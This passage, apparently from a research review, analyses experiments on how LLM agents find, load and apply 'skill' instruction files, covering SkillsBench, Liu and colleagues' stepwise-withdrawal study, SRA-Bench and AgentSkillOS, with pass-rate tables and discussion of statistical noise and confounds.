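| Skill | 79.2% |

A short plan didn't help the agent, so brief instructions aren't enough on their own. But the plan contained only what a reader could get from the task text, while the skill drew on earlier attempts at the same task. The workflow memory is a fairer comparison, and the skill beat it by 17 points. Even so, the two differed in placement as well as content, because the workflow memory was in the prompt and the skill was in a file. The scores also match those for material from successful attempts only, the condition in which the skill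 does best.

In one matched set, the agent had to speed up a web shop's checkout to under 800 milliseconds while still calling the services it depends on. With no help, the agent's version finished in 7 milliseconds but failed a check that it had called those services. With the workflow memory, the agent fetched the user and the settings together and waited for both before requesting the user's profile, and checkout took 915 milliseconds. With the skill, which advised starting each request as soon as the information it needs has arrived, the agent requested the profile once it had the user, without waiting for the settings, and checkout took about 710 milliseconds.

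A language model compared the runs in each set and labelled how the skill had affected the agent. In 65.7% of cases it chose "procedural anchor", meaning the skill supplied a usable order of steps, a checklist or a way to verify the work. In only 4.5% it chose "knowledge injection", meaning the skill supplied facts the agent lacked. A person checked the study's categories of success and failure, but not these labels.

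The 4.5% probably doesn't apply to skills that people write. The skills in this study came from agents' own attempts at the tasks, so they could contain only what an agent already knew or had discovered. An expert can include a data source or a convention that no model would have found. Several of the largest gains in SkillsBench came from skills of that kind.

Problems with setting up the environment fell from 5.3% of runs with no help to 0.2% with a skill, but cases where the agent misapplied or ignored guidance rose from 0.8% to 10.0%. These application failures occurred even though the agent didn't have to search for a skill.

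### Skills written for the test

The flood-days task is an extreme case of how much expert knowledge can help. Liu and colleagues found that its skills came close to a complete solution. In the June version of SkillsBench, the pass rate on what appears to be the same task rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. Li and colleagues credit a skill that names the standard statistical method and gives the exact function calls.

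*SkillsBench Review* argues that the problem is general. Every skill file its reviewers examined came from the task's author. One task asks how hedge funds' holdings changed between two quarters, and its skill includes a script for comparing holdings "from 2025-q2 to 2025-q3", the same quarters as in the question. The skill doesn't contain the answer, but its author clearly had this task in mind. Agents passed the task 68.5% of the time with skills and never without them. The review concludes that the 16.2-point average may be an upper bound, since agents outside the benchmark have to find skills written for a related job.

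Li and colleagues come closest to a reply in their rules for contributors. A skill must apply to a class of tasks, and it must not contain commands that solve the task or file names, constants or other values from it. An automated audit looks for violations, and human reviewers check that the skill would be useful elsewhere. The hedge-fund skill seems to have got past both checks. The June paper also concedes that the benchmark is an "optimistic scenario". The benchmark's skills average 10.1 out of 12 on the paper's quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

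Their advice to skill authors weakens the defence further. They draw on the ten tasks with the largest gains to recommend stating the exact file format the test script inspects and the property it checks. This is good advice when the format is part of the job, but it can also raise the pass rate without making the agent better at similar jobs.

A large gain from handing an agent a skill is weak evidence that the skill is good. A good skill helps with many tasks of its kind, including ones its author never saw, but SkillsBench mostly tests skills on the tasks they came with. Tailoring skills to the test tasks can't explain every gain, though, because Llama-3.3-70B gained 16.6 points with skills from which Su and colleagues had removed benchmark-specific details.

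*SkillsBench Review* suggests having different people write the task and the skill, with the skill's author seeing only a general description of the work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) instead asks experts in materials science and biology to contribute research tasks along with the skills they use for them. It will compare agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill, or a library to choose from, but the November paper describes only the design.

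Because the paired runs differ only in the skill, they can show that a particular text raised a particular model's pass rate on a particular set of tasks, but not how the agent would do with a skill that a stranger wrote for a slightly different job. An agent can also score higher than it does with the handed skill. With Opus 4.6, OpenSkill's skills scored 59.9% on software tasks, compared with 38.8% for the human-written ones.

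## Experiments that withdraw help one step at a time

In SkillsBench, the right skills are already in the agent's folder. An agent using a registry has to find them among thousands of others, and sometimes nobody has written them. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment that tests conditions between these two. It starts with an agent that has the right skills and an instruction to load them, then takes away one kind of help at a time until the agent has no skills.

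### The six conditions

Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 skills through two registries, skillhub.club and skills.sh, keeping only those with permissive licences and dropping duplicates. Three models attempted 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each condition: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in the harness Terminus-2, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in Qwen-Code. The conditions were:

1. **Forced loading.** The right skills are in the agent's folder, and the prompt tells it to load them all.
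2. **Free loading.** The folder is the same, but the agent decides what to load. This is the usual SkillsBench set-up.
3. **Distractors.** The right skills are still there, along with enough distractors to bring the total to five.
4. **Search.** The model searches the whole collection, which now includes the right skills, and the folder holds its top five results.
5. **Search without the right skills.** The model searches the same collection after the experimenters have taken the right skills out.
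6. **No skills.**

Going from forced to free loading removes the instruction to load skills. With distractors added, the agent can no longer assume that everything in the folder is relevant. In the search condition, the folder is no longer guaranteed to contain the right skills. Removing those skills from the collection leaves the agent to adapt skills that people wrote for other jobs.

The distractors are few but hard to dismiss, because they come from a search for skills that suit the task. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) found an average of 2.5 right skills per task across 82 SkillsBench tasks. Filling each folder up to five skills therefore adds about 2.5 distractors on average, and none for the few tasks that already have five or more right skills.

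In Liu and colleagues' published code, the model searches for skills in one session, where it writes queries, reads the results and records a ranked list. A script then copies the top five skills into the task's folder, and a new session attempts the task. An agent that discovers halfway through the task that a skill doesn't fit can't search again, although it could on a real registry.

### What each model lost

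| Pass rate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced loading | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Free loading | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Distractors | 43.5% | not stated in the text | 33.7% |
| Search | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search without the right skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude's score fell 4.2 points when it had to decide what to load and another 7.7 when distractors were added to the right skills. It fell 3.4 more when Claude had to search for skills, and a further 1.7 when the right ones were removed from the collection. The final score was 3.0 points above Claude's score with no skills. Choosing among skills already in the folder accounted for 11.9 points of the drop, over three times as much as searching for them.

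Qwen3.5 lost 9.6 points when it had to decide which skills to load, but scored 2.1 points higher with distractors than without, for a net loss of 7.5 points from choosing. It lost about as much, 7.0 points, when it had to search for skills, and another 7.0 when the collection no longer contained the right ones.

Kimi K2.5's score depended mostly on whether the collection contained the right skills. The instruction to load them made no real difference, and distractors and search together lowered the score by 5.4 points. Removing the right skills from the collection lowered it by 13.7 points, leaving it 2.0 points below Kimi's no-skill score.

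The finding that choosing skills lowers scores more than searching for them comes from Claude's results. All three models declined overall, but they lost points at different stages, which Liu and colleagues' description of a steady decline leaves out.

### Loading rates

Liu and colleagues also recorded how often each agent loaded at least one skill:

| Runs that loaded any skill | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
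|---|---|---|---|
| Free loading | 62.2% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Search | 44.4% | 69.7% | 65.5% |
| Search without the right skills | 16.3% | 37.7% | 54.8% |

Claude often failed to load the right skills even when they were available. It loaded all of them in 49% of runs when its folder held only those skills, and in 31% when the folder also held distractors. But it was also the most discriminating of the three. When the right skills weren't available, it usually loaded nothing, while Qwen still loaded something in more than half its runs.

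When loading was optional, Kimi opened skills much more often than Claude but gained only slightly more over its no-skill score (17.1 points, against Claude's 15.8). Forcing Kimi to load every skill added nothing further. One reason is that only about 14% of its runs had loaded no skill before, so the instruction could change few runs. Another is that an agent must also follow the skills it loads, and Kimi failed most tasks even with the right instructions loaded.

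Some of this could be due to the harness, since each model ran in a different one. *SkillsBench* had already shown that the same model can open skills far more often in one harness than in another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found that the benefit varies too: the same skills raised a GPT model's pass rate by 11.9 points in Codex, 17.2 in OpenClaw and 19.5 in OpenCode. The gain was smallest in Codex, where the model's pass rate without skills was highest.

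Loading rates don't explain Claude's losses very well either. If Claude obeyed the instruction to load everything, switching from forced to free loading stopped 51% of runs from loading all the right skills, and the pass rate fell by 4.2 points. Adding distractors stopped only another 18% of runs from doing so, but the pass rate fell by a further 7.7 points. If those 18% account for the whole second drop, their chance of passing fell by an average of 43 percentage points, more than twice the 20 points that forced loading added to Claude's pass rate in total.

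Claude may have first skipped the skills it didn't need, and the distractors may then have hidden some that it did need. The distractors may also have done harm in other ways, such as by giving Claude bad instructions. Or the 7.7 points may be partly luck.

### Which steps exceed noise

The text of Liu and colleagues' paper gives no error margins. Each score in the table averages 252 runs (84 tasks with three attempts each), and similar experiments suggest a margin of about 8 points either way. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), skills raised the pass rate of Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort by 9.8 points over 388 episodes, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 16.5, or 6.7 points either way. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the margin for 252 runs would be about 8.3 points. Scaling the interval from the 528 matched sets in *Demystifying Agent Skills* the same way gives 7.7.

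A step of less than about 8 points could therefore be due to chance. This threshold is rough because the margin also depends on how consistently an agent passes or fails the same task. Calculating proper intervals would require the individual task results.

By this standard, none of the five steps shows a clearly real change for Claude, although its 7.7-point loss from distractors comes close. Qwen's 9.6-point loss from free loading and Kimi's 13.7-point loss when the right skills were removed both pass, but only Kimi's would still pass after correcting for the number of steps in the table. At the bottom of the table, Claude finished 3.0 points above its no-skill score, and the other two models finished slightly below theirs. These differences are too small to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills.

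Larger score differences are more reliable. Claude's 11.9-point drop from forced loading to distractors is probably real, as is its 11.1-point drop from free loading to search. But the comparison between choosing and searching is weak, because both drops depend on the same score, 43.5% with distractors. If bad luck made that score 3 points too low, the drop from choosing would be 8.9 points instead of 11.9, and the drop from searching would be 6.4 instead of 3.4.

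Results for single tasks are much noisier. If an agent passes a task half the time, two sets of three attempts will differ by at least two passes about 22% of the time, even when nothing has changed. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure* (2026), which reanalyses SkillsBench to account for noise, observes that later researchers often act on the gains and drops of individual tasks.

More runs would help, and so would tasks on which skills matter more. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) kept only tasks that agents rarely passed without skills and passed much more often with the right ones. On its test tasks, the right skills raised the average pass rate from 16.8% to 67.6%. With a gain of about 50 points instead of about 16, it would be much easier to see at which step an agent loses it.

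### Whether the steps are causes

Apart from noise, each step measures the effect of its change, but only at that point in the fixed order Liu and colleagues used. Removing the right skills from the collection lowered Claude's score by just 1.7 points, but the score had already fallen to 40.1%, only 4.7 points above its no-skill score. The removal couldn't have lowered it by much more than 4.7 points unless the remaining skills did harm. Kimi was still 11.7 points above its no-skill score at the same stage, so its score could fall much further.

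The paper describes three factors: whether the prompt tells the agent to load every skill, whether the experimenter or the agent finds the skills, and whether the right skills are available. Testing every combination would take eight conditions. Liu and colleagues ran four, plus a version of one with distractors added. Besides the run in which the experimenter supplies general-purpose skills, the most useful missing condition is one in which the agent searches for skills and is told to load all those it finds. Liu and colleagues told agents to load everything only when they had supplied the right skills.

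Telling Claude to load all five search results would help explain its 40.1% pass rate. Its search returned 65.5% of the right skills, but in 55.6% of runs it loaded nothing. If the instruction raised the pass rate to around 50%, the main problem would be that Claude leaves useful skills unopened. If the rate stayed near 40%, skills missing from the results or distracting text would be more likely causes. The test would use few tokens, since five SKILL.md files at the recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens each total 25,000.

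Even then, the search condition would change two things at once. When a search misses a right skill, another skill takes its place in the folder, so the agent loses useful instructions and gains a distractor. An experimenter could separate these effects by starting with a folder that contains the right skills and deleting the ones the search missed, without replacing them.

### Rewriting the skills that a search finds

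Liu and colleagues then tested two ways to recover some of the lost points by having an agent rewrite the skills its search had found.

In the first, called query-specific refinement, the agent sees the task. It works in the task's container, with the same data and software, and reads all the retrieved skills. It then attempts the task while consulting them, noting which parts help and which mislead. Afterward it writes new skills that combine the useful material with what it had to work out for itself. It gets one round and can't see the benchmark's tests. A fresh session then attempts the task with the new skills.

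In the second method, query-agnostic refinement, the agent rewrites each skill separately, without seeing the task. It invents requests the skill might serve, runs an agent on them with and without the skill, compares the results and revises the text. A registry could in principle do this once for every skill it holds. Rewriting all 34,198 skills was too expensive, so Liu and colleagues rewrote only those the searches had returned. They couldn't test this method with Kimi because Terminus-2 doesn't support the subagents the method needs.

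They ran both methods on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 command-line tasks come with no skills of their own:

| Pass rate | No skills | Found skills | Rewritten for the task | Rewritten without seeing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SkillsBench, right skills in the collection** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 40.1% | 48.2% | 42.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 33.5% | 26.7% | not run |
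| Qwen3.5 | 20.5% | 26.7% | 30.8% | 26.2% |
| **SkillsBench, right skills removed** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 19.8% | 23.1% | not run |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.5% | 19.7% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.6% | 50.6% | 56.2% | not run |
| Qwen3.5 | 44.7% | 44.2% | 49.1% | 44.9% |

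Rewriting for the task helped in seven of the nine comparisons. On SkillsBench, Claude gained 8.1 points when the collection included the right skills, recovering most of the 11.1 points it lost when it had to search for skills instead of loading them freely. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, all three models improved, by 4.1 to 5.6 points. None of these gains is convincing alone, but their average of 4.9 points is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. Rewriting without seeing the task had no clear effect.

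A Terminal-Bench task shows how rewriting can help. The agent had to split a neural network's weights across several processors. Its search found two useful skills, but it loaded only the one that explained how to split the weights. Its code then exchanged gradients incorrectly and failed whenever there was more than one processor. The skill the agent hadn't loaded showed how to write custom gradient functions. The rewriting agent combined the two skills, and the next attempt passed every test.

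The method also gives the agent a practice attempt, which the no-skill agent doesn't get. The new skill can include whatever the agent learned from trying the task, even if it was unrelated to the skills it found. Liu and colleagues list no run in which an agent practises without retrieved skills and writes notes for a second attempt. Such a run would show how much practice alone helps.

The results without the right skills are a partial substitute, because the agent got the same practice in those runs. Rewriting raised Claude's loading rate from 16.3% to 61.1%, but its pass rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Practice alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the 8.1-point gain, at least for Claude. The result also shows that getting an agent to open more skills doesn't help if they don't contain what it needs.

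### Does rewriting only multiply quality?

Liu and colleagues conclude from this pattern that rewriting multiplies the quality of the skills found but doesn't generate new knowledge. An agent can select, correct and combine useful instructions, but it can't do this for a file format or data source that the search results don't cover.

GPT-5.4 rated how well each set of retrieved skills covered its task, from 1 (nothing relevant) to 5 (everything needed). Average scores were between 3.83 and 4.08 on Terminal-Bench and on SkillsBench with the right skills in the collection. On SkillsBench without those skills, they were between 3.31 and 3.49. Rewriting the skills for the task produced larger gains where coverage was higher.

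The evidence only weakly supports the word "multiplier". Rewriting for the task added an average of 3.3 points in the six comparisons with higher coverage and 1.5 in the three with lower coverage. The gap is small because Kimi lost 6.8 points on SkillsBench, even though its retrieved skills covered the tasks fairly well. Without that case, the higher-coverage average is 5.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that Kimi misjudged which skills were useful. That is possible, but if so, retrieving good skills isn't enough. Qwen's largest gain on SkillsBench, 4.9 points, came from rewriting without seeing the task, after the right skills had been removed from the collection. That is the opposite of what we would expect from a multiplier, although it could be noise.

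In *SkillSeek*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reimplemented rewriting for the task and also got mixed results. Qwen3.5 scored higher on the large collection but lower on a small, hand-picked one.

Liu and colleagues tested only one round of revision with no access to the tests, so the claim that rewriting can't create quality is best limited to that case. OpenSkill, which looks facts up and tests its drafts, nearly matched human-written skills on SkillsBench. With skills from *Skill∞* (2026), a method for improving skills recursively, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 66.5% of SkillsBench tasks, compared with 61.2% with the human-written ones. A system that can do research or learn from repeated trials has sources of knowledge beyond the text it started with.

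### Newer models

No one appears to have rerun all six conditions on newer models, but several experiments repeat parts of the design.

Vals AI has repeated the comparison between free loading and no skills, most recently in November 2026, with three attempts per task. In the ten models for which it lists a gain, skills added between 17.6 points (Grok 4.6) and 25.4 points (MiniMax-M3). Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15.8 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so some newer models have at least as much to lose when they have to find and choose skills themselves, which Vals AI didn't test.

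*Lost in Implicit Routing* comes closest to repeating the distractor step. Liu, Chen and Zhang kept the right skills installed and added up to 1,000 random ones. With all 1,000, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 30.9% of the right skills, down from 81.3%. But the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, a difference of one task out of 37. GPT-5.4's share fell further, from 54.1% to 43.2%. Across three open models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) on 82 tasks, ten extra skills did no harm, but 1,000 reduced the average from 51.6% to 38.6%.

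This doesn't fit easily with the 7.7 points that Claude lost to two or three distractors. One difference is that random skills are easier to dismiss than skills chosen for their similarity to the task. The scoring is also more forgiving, because an agent that drops from passing all three attempts to passing one still counts as solving the task. However, *Demystifying Agent Skills* tested both similar and random distractors with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found that task success stayed stable. As the pool grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of right skills among those the agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The stable task success, together with the noise in the original result, makes 7.7 points look like a high estimate of how much a few distractors usually lower the score.

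*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of searching a library that has no skills written for the task. A separate agent searched 10,000 public skills, selected a few and wrote a short guide to using them. Compared with no skills, GPT-5.2 gained 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 mini gained 4.0, similar to the gains of 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.0 for Kimi K2.5 in the earlier experiment. GPT-5.5, which already scored 79.8% without skills, lost 1.7 points. Its score on the 30 hardest tasks fell from 72.1% to 62.1%, so a strong model can do worse when given skills that were not written for the task.

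*SkillBuffBench* plans to test 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each in the same four harnesses. This would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, which Liu and colleagues' design can't do. But the benchmark has only four tasks so far, with three attempts at each, so every score would average just 12 runs. It also has no distractor condition between hand-picked skills and a whole installed library, so the difference that the paper attributes to discovery will also include mistakes in choosing and loading skills.

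## Benchmarks that score finding, loading and applying separately

Liu and colleagues' experiment has 84 tasks, too few to show reliably at which stage an agent loses most. SRA-Bench, which Su and colleagues published in April 2026, has 5,400 problems, so chance rarely produces a difference of more than about 2 points between two conditions. It also records what the search returned and what the model loaded.

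### Building SRA-Bench

Su and colleagues took the problems from six existing datasets.

| Dataset | What the model must do | Problems | Right skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | Apply a named theorem | 747 | 320 |
| LogicBench | Draw an inference from a short story | 760 | 19 |
| ToolQA | Look up answers in databases and documents | 1,430 | 14 |
| MedCalc-Bench | Calculate a clinical value from a patient note | 1,100 | 55 |
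| CHAMP | Solve competition mathematics problems | 223 | 89 |
| BigCodeBench | Write a Python function | 1,140 | 139 |

The datasets already label their problems by features such as the theorem, medical calculator or Python library involved, and each label got one skill. The skill for creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, explains which body weight to use for underweight, normal and overweight patients, then gives the formula and Python functions that compute it. Problems in CHAMP and BigCodeBench can have several right skills. Only 2.4% of the 26,262 skills in the full pool are right for at least one problem.

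A language model drafted each skill after seeing problems from the benchmark, usually with their answers, which created a serious risk that test content would leak into the skills. The draft on valuing shares by their dividends used one of the test questions, about a $5 dividend growing at 6% a year, as its worked example. An expert replaced that example with a new one and added a step-by-step method for companies whose growth rate changes.

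This protection is weakest for ToolQA, where the drafting model also saw the templates used to generate the questions. The finished skill for hard calendar questions includes the path of the calendar file, code for reading it and the date format it uses. It contains no answers, but it's closer to a manual for one dataset than to a reusable skill. But each ToolQA skill serves about 100 questions and each medical skill serves 20, so they can't be tailored to a single question the way the hedge-fund skill in SkillsBench is. The TheoremQA skills serve only two or three questions each.

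### Five ways to give a model a skill

Two of Su and colleagues' five conditions are the usual no-skill and handed-skill runs. In the other three, BM25 searches the pool using the text of the problem:

- **Top result inserted.** The harness puts the full text of the first result into the prompt, whatever it is.
- **Forced choice.** The model must pick one of the first 50 results from their names and descriptions, and the harness inserts its full text.
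- **Free choice.** The model sees the same 50 but may load none, one or several. The prompt encourages loading by telling it that skills "often contain critical details that general knowledge may miss".

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 29.8% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| Top result inserted | 32.7% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| Forced choice | 37.0% | 59.2% | 62.8% |
| Free choice | 36.3% | 48.5% | 59.9% |
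| Right skill handed over | 44.5% | 64.4% | 67.5% |
| *Problems where the model loaded a skill in the free-choice run* | 72.1% | 11.1% | 54.1% |

Inserting the top result raised Llama-3.3-70B's score by only 4.9 points, mainly because the top result was usually the wrong skill. Across the six datasets, BM25 ranked a correct skill first for about 31% of problems. When Llama reordered the 50 results, it ranked a correct skill first for about 63%, and inserting the skill it ranked first raised the score to 58.3%.

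Multiplying recall by the gain Llama shows when handed the skill predicts improvements of 5.2 and 10.4 points, close to the actual 4.9 and 10.5. The same calculation was far off for Claude Opus 4.6. It probably works better here because the harness inserts the skill, so the model can't leave it unopened.

On MedCalc-Bench, reordering the search results raised recall at 1 by 60 points, averaged over six models, and raised accuracy by 21. The project site of Su and colleagues presents this as evidence that better search isn't enough, but the accuracy gain is about as large as the better ranking could be expected to produce. Being handed the right skill adds only about 33 points on that dataset, so ranking it first for another 60% of the problems should add about 20. CHAMP is better evidence for the site's claim, since accuracy there fell by about 2 points when the ranking improved, but it has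 only 223 problems.

### Choosing whether to load and which skill to load

The forced-choice and free-choice runs help separate picking a suitable skill from deciding whether to use one. Llama-3.3-70B is reasonably good at picking a skill but seldom loads one when loading is optional. In the forced-choice run, it recovered 69% of the gain it got from being handed the right skill. In the free-choice run, it recovered 4%, and it loaded a skill on only 11.1% of problems and almost never on programming problems.

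Qwen3-235B, a stronger model, recovered 67% of its gain when forced to choose, about the same share as Llama. When free to choose, it recovered 46%. The two models therefore differ much more in how often they load skills than in how well they pick them. Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than either but loads skills often, and it scored almost the same in both runs.

GPT-5.4 seems to have the same weakness as Llama-3.3-70B, to a lesser degree. On problems where a correct skill was among the 50, it loaded any skill only 36.6% of the time. When it did, it loaded a correct one about 95% of the time. Su and colleagues report loading rates for GPT-5.4 but no scores with skills, so how much its low loading rate hurts its performance is unknown.

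Llama-3.3-70B's losses can be roughly split by estimating the discovery loss and counting the rest as use loss. The search returned no right skill for 880 problems, or 16% of the total. If those problems would have gained the average 16.6 points with a right skill, the discovery loss is about 2.7 points. That is half of the 5.2 points Llama lost in the forced-choice run, but only a sixth of the 15.9 points it lost in the free-choice run.

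Some of that use loss may come from differences between the two runs other than the decision to load. In the forced-choice run, the model answers a separate question about which skill is most relevant before it starts the problem. In the free-choice run, it works with 50 descriptions in its prompt and has to issue a loading command in the right format. On MedCalc-Bench, Llama loaded a skill for 0.9% of problems but still scored 5.6 points higher than with no skills, perhaps because the descriptions helped it recall details that a formula needs. On TheoremQA, it scored 6.3 points lower than with no skills. A run that shows the 50 descriptions but doesn't allow loading would measure the effect of the descriptions alone.

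### Distractors beside the right skill

Su and colleagues also ran a test in which the right skill was always among the candidates. They added zero, two, four or eight distractors from the top results of BM25 and of BGE, a search model that matches texts by meaning, and then shuffled the candidates.

When the harness inserted the full text of every candidate, accuracy fell sharply as distractors were added. The right instructions were always in the prompt, so neither the search nor a decision not to load can explain the fall. The model failed at application, because it had up to nine sets of instructions and didn't reliably follow the right one. In a similar test, *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that Qwen3-14B could handle easy and medium distractors but not hard ones. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem on longer tasks in most of the agents they tested.

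Accuracy varied less as distractors were added when the model saw only names and descriptions and decided what to load than when it was given the full texts. With many distractors, about half of the models did at least as well this way as with the full texts. But a model's accuracy can also be steady because it rarely loads anything, so it was getting little benefit from the right skill even before distractors were added.

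### Whether loading tracks relevance and need

A sensible agent would load skills more often when a right one is available, and more often on problems it can't solve alone. Su and colleagues used the free-choice run to check both. For the second check, they took only the 4,520 problems with a right skill among the 50 candidates and sorted them by whether the same model had solved them in the no-skill run.

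| Share of problems where the model loaded a skill | Right skill among the 50 | No right skill among the 50 | Solved without a skill | Failed without a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 64.1% | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 35.3% | 59.5% | 56.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.5% | 8.2% | 45.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 3.6% | 34.4% | 40.2% |

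GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 loaded skills far less often when no suitable one was available. The smaller models loaded them at roughly the same rate either way, a pattern the paper's abstract attributes to agents in general. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 similarly loaded skills less often when none was suitable.

The two columns cover different problems, though. GPT-5.4 loaded a skill on 74.7% of medical calculations and 0.4% of logic problems, and BM25 is much better at finding skills for the medical ones. Some of GPT-5.4's 33-point difference therefore comes from the kinds of problem the search misses. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because logic problems make up fewer than half of the misses, but a comparison within each dataset would be more convincing.

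The models look worse at loading skills according to need. Across the eight models Su and colleagues tested, the average loading rate was 36.9% both on problems the model had solved alone and on those it had failed. GPT-5.4 did best, loading skills 5.8 percentage points more often on problems it had failed. Llama-3.1-8B loaded them 15.1 points less often on the ones it had failed.

I don't think Llama-3.1-8B's result shows that it is bad at identifying when a skill is needed. The model loaded a skill on 2.9% of ToolQA questions and on at least 86% of problems in every other dataset. It also failed most ToolQA questions, so they make up a large share of its failures and lower the loading rate among them. Even if loading were unrelated to need within each dataset, these differences between datasets would produce a gap of roughly 13 to 17 points.

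The test also measures need imprecisely. Most LogicBench problems are yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time, and each lucky guess counts as a problem that needed no skill. This makes the two groups more alike than they should be. The results are consistent with models ignoring need, but the test would also miss a moderate sensitivity to it.

Loading an unneeded skill can do harm. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) argues that even a relevant skill helps only at certain points in a task. Its training method teaches a model when to skip a skill by comparing pairs of runs that differ in that choice. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the trained model's success rate was 7.8 points higher than with no skills and 10.9 points higher than the untrained model's with skills. Before training, skills had lowered the success rate by about 3 points.

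### AgentSkillOS

SRA-Bench has one pool size, but *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, March 2026) compares pools of 200, 1,000 and 200,000 skills. Its system, AgentSkillOS, sorts skills into a tree of categories, and a language model works down the tree to find up to eight for a task. AgentSkillOS then divides the task into subtasks, assigns a skill to each and works out which subtasks must come first. In the largest pool, the tree holds only about 10,000 skills, chosen mostly by number of installs, and a separate similarity search covers the rest.

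The 30 tasks ask for finished products such as a slide deck, a teaching video or a web page. Claude Opus 4.5 judged pairs of results, seeing each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. The published scores give the best method 100 and the worst 0 within each pool, so they can't show whether a method got better or worse as the pool grew. The win counts are easier to interpret. The table below counts a tie as half a win:

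| Share of comparisons won | 200 skills | 1,000 skills | 200,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSkillOS, best-scoring version | 75% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude Code with the whole pool | 38% | 47% | 38% |
| Claude Code with no skills | 28% | 33% | 31% |

Claude Code did slightly better with the whole pool than with no skills, by 10, 14 and 7 percentage points. Thirty tasks are too few to establish whether the gain changes with pool size.

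Li, Mu and colleagues also gave Claude Code either the right skills or the ones the tree search had found. AgentSkillOS beat it in both cases, though by less when Claude Code had the right skills. AgentSkillOS did only modestly better when it was given the right skills than when it had to search for them. These results suggest that relying on the tree search lowers performance only slightly, and that most of the system's advantage comes from how it organises the work. However, Opus 4.5 did the searching and planning for AgentSkillOS, while the plain Claude Code runs used only the weaker Sonnet 4.5, so some of the advantage may come from having a better model write the plan.

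### Skills that the harness leaves out

According to Li, Mu and colleagues, Claude Code gets weak results with the whole pool of skills because more of them never reach the model as the pool grows.

According to a December 2025 blog post, *claude code skills not triggering* (2025), Claude Code at that time limited the skill names and descriptions in its system prompt to 15,000 characters, or about 4,000 tokens. It left out skills beyond the limit without warning, and the prompt included an instruction never to use an unlisted skill. At about 100 tokens per skill, the limit leaves room for around 40 skills. If the same limit applied in Li, Mu and colleagues' runs, the prompt would have listed a fifth of the smallest pool and almost none of the largest.

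If the harness leaves a skill's description out of the prompt, the model can't choose to load that skill. This is a discovery failure, and a better model wouldn't fix it. But a researcher who installed 200 skills, including the right one, will probably record a use loss, because the failure looks like poor judgement by the model. To avoid this error, the researcher can save the prompt the model received and count the search as successful only if the prompt contains the right skill's description.

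According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code's list now always includes every skill's name, but descriptions share a budget of 1% of the model's context window. For a model with a 200,000-token window, that's about 2,000 tokens, or 20 full descriptions. When the list is too long, Claude Code drops descriptions, starting with those of the skills the user invokes least. A skill just installed from a registry has no history of use, so it may be among the first to lose its description.

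This can affect quite small collections. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, a developer with 84 skills installed reports finding by accident that five were reaching the model as names only. None of the five had ever loaded automatically. SRA-Bench avoids the problem by writing all 50 descriptions into the prompt, so it can't explain Llama-3.3-70B's low loading rate.

How often a model opens a skill whose description it can see depends on the harness, as it did in SkillsBench. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in both Claude Code and Codex on 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill. GLM-5.1 opened the skill on 32.4% of tasks in Claude Code and 70.6% in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.7 opened it more often in Claude Code (96.6%) than in Codex (83.6%). The loading rates measured with SRA-Bench's simple prompts may therefore not apply to either product.

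### Longer tasks and newer models

Most SRA-Bench problems are short questions with one answer. Applying a skill often means putting the right numbers into a formula, which is much simpler than following a procedure through a long task. Nearly all the models in the benchmark's score table are small or old by late 2026 standards.

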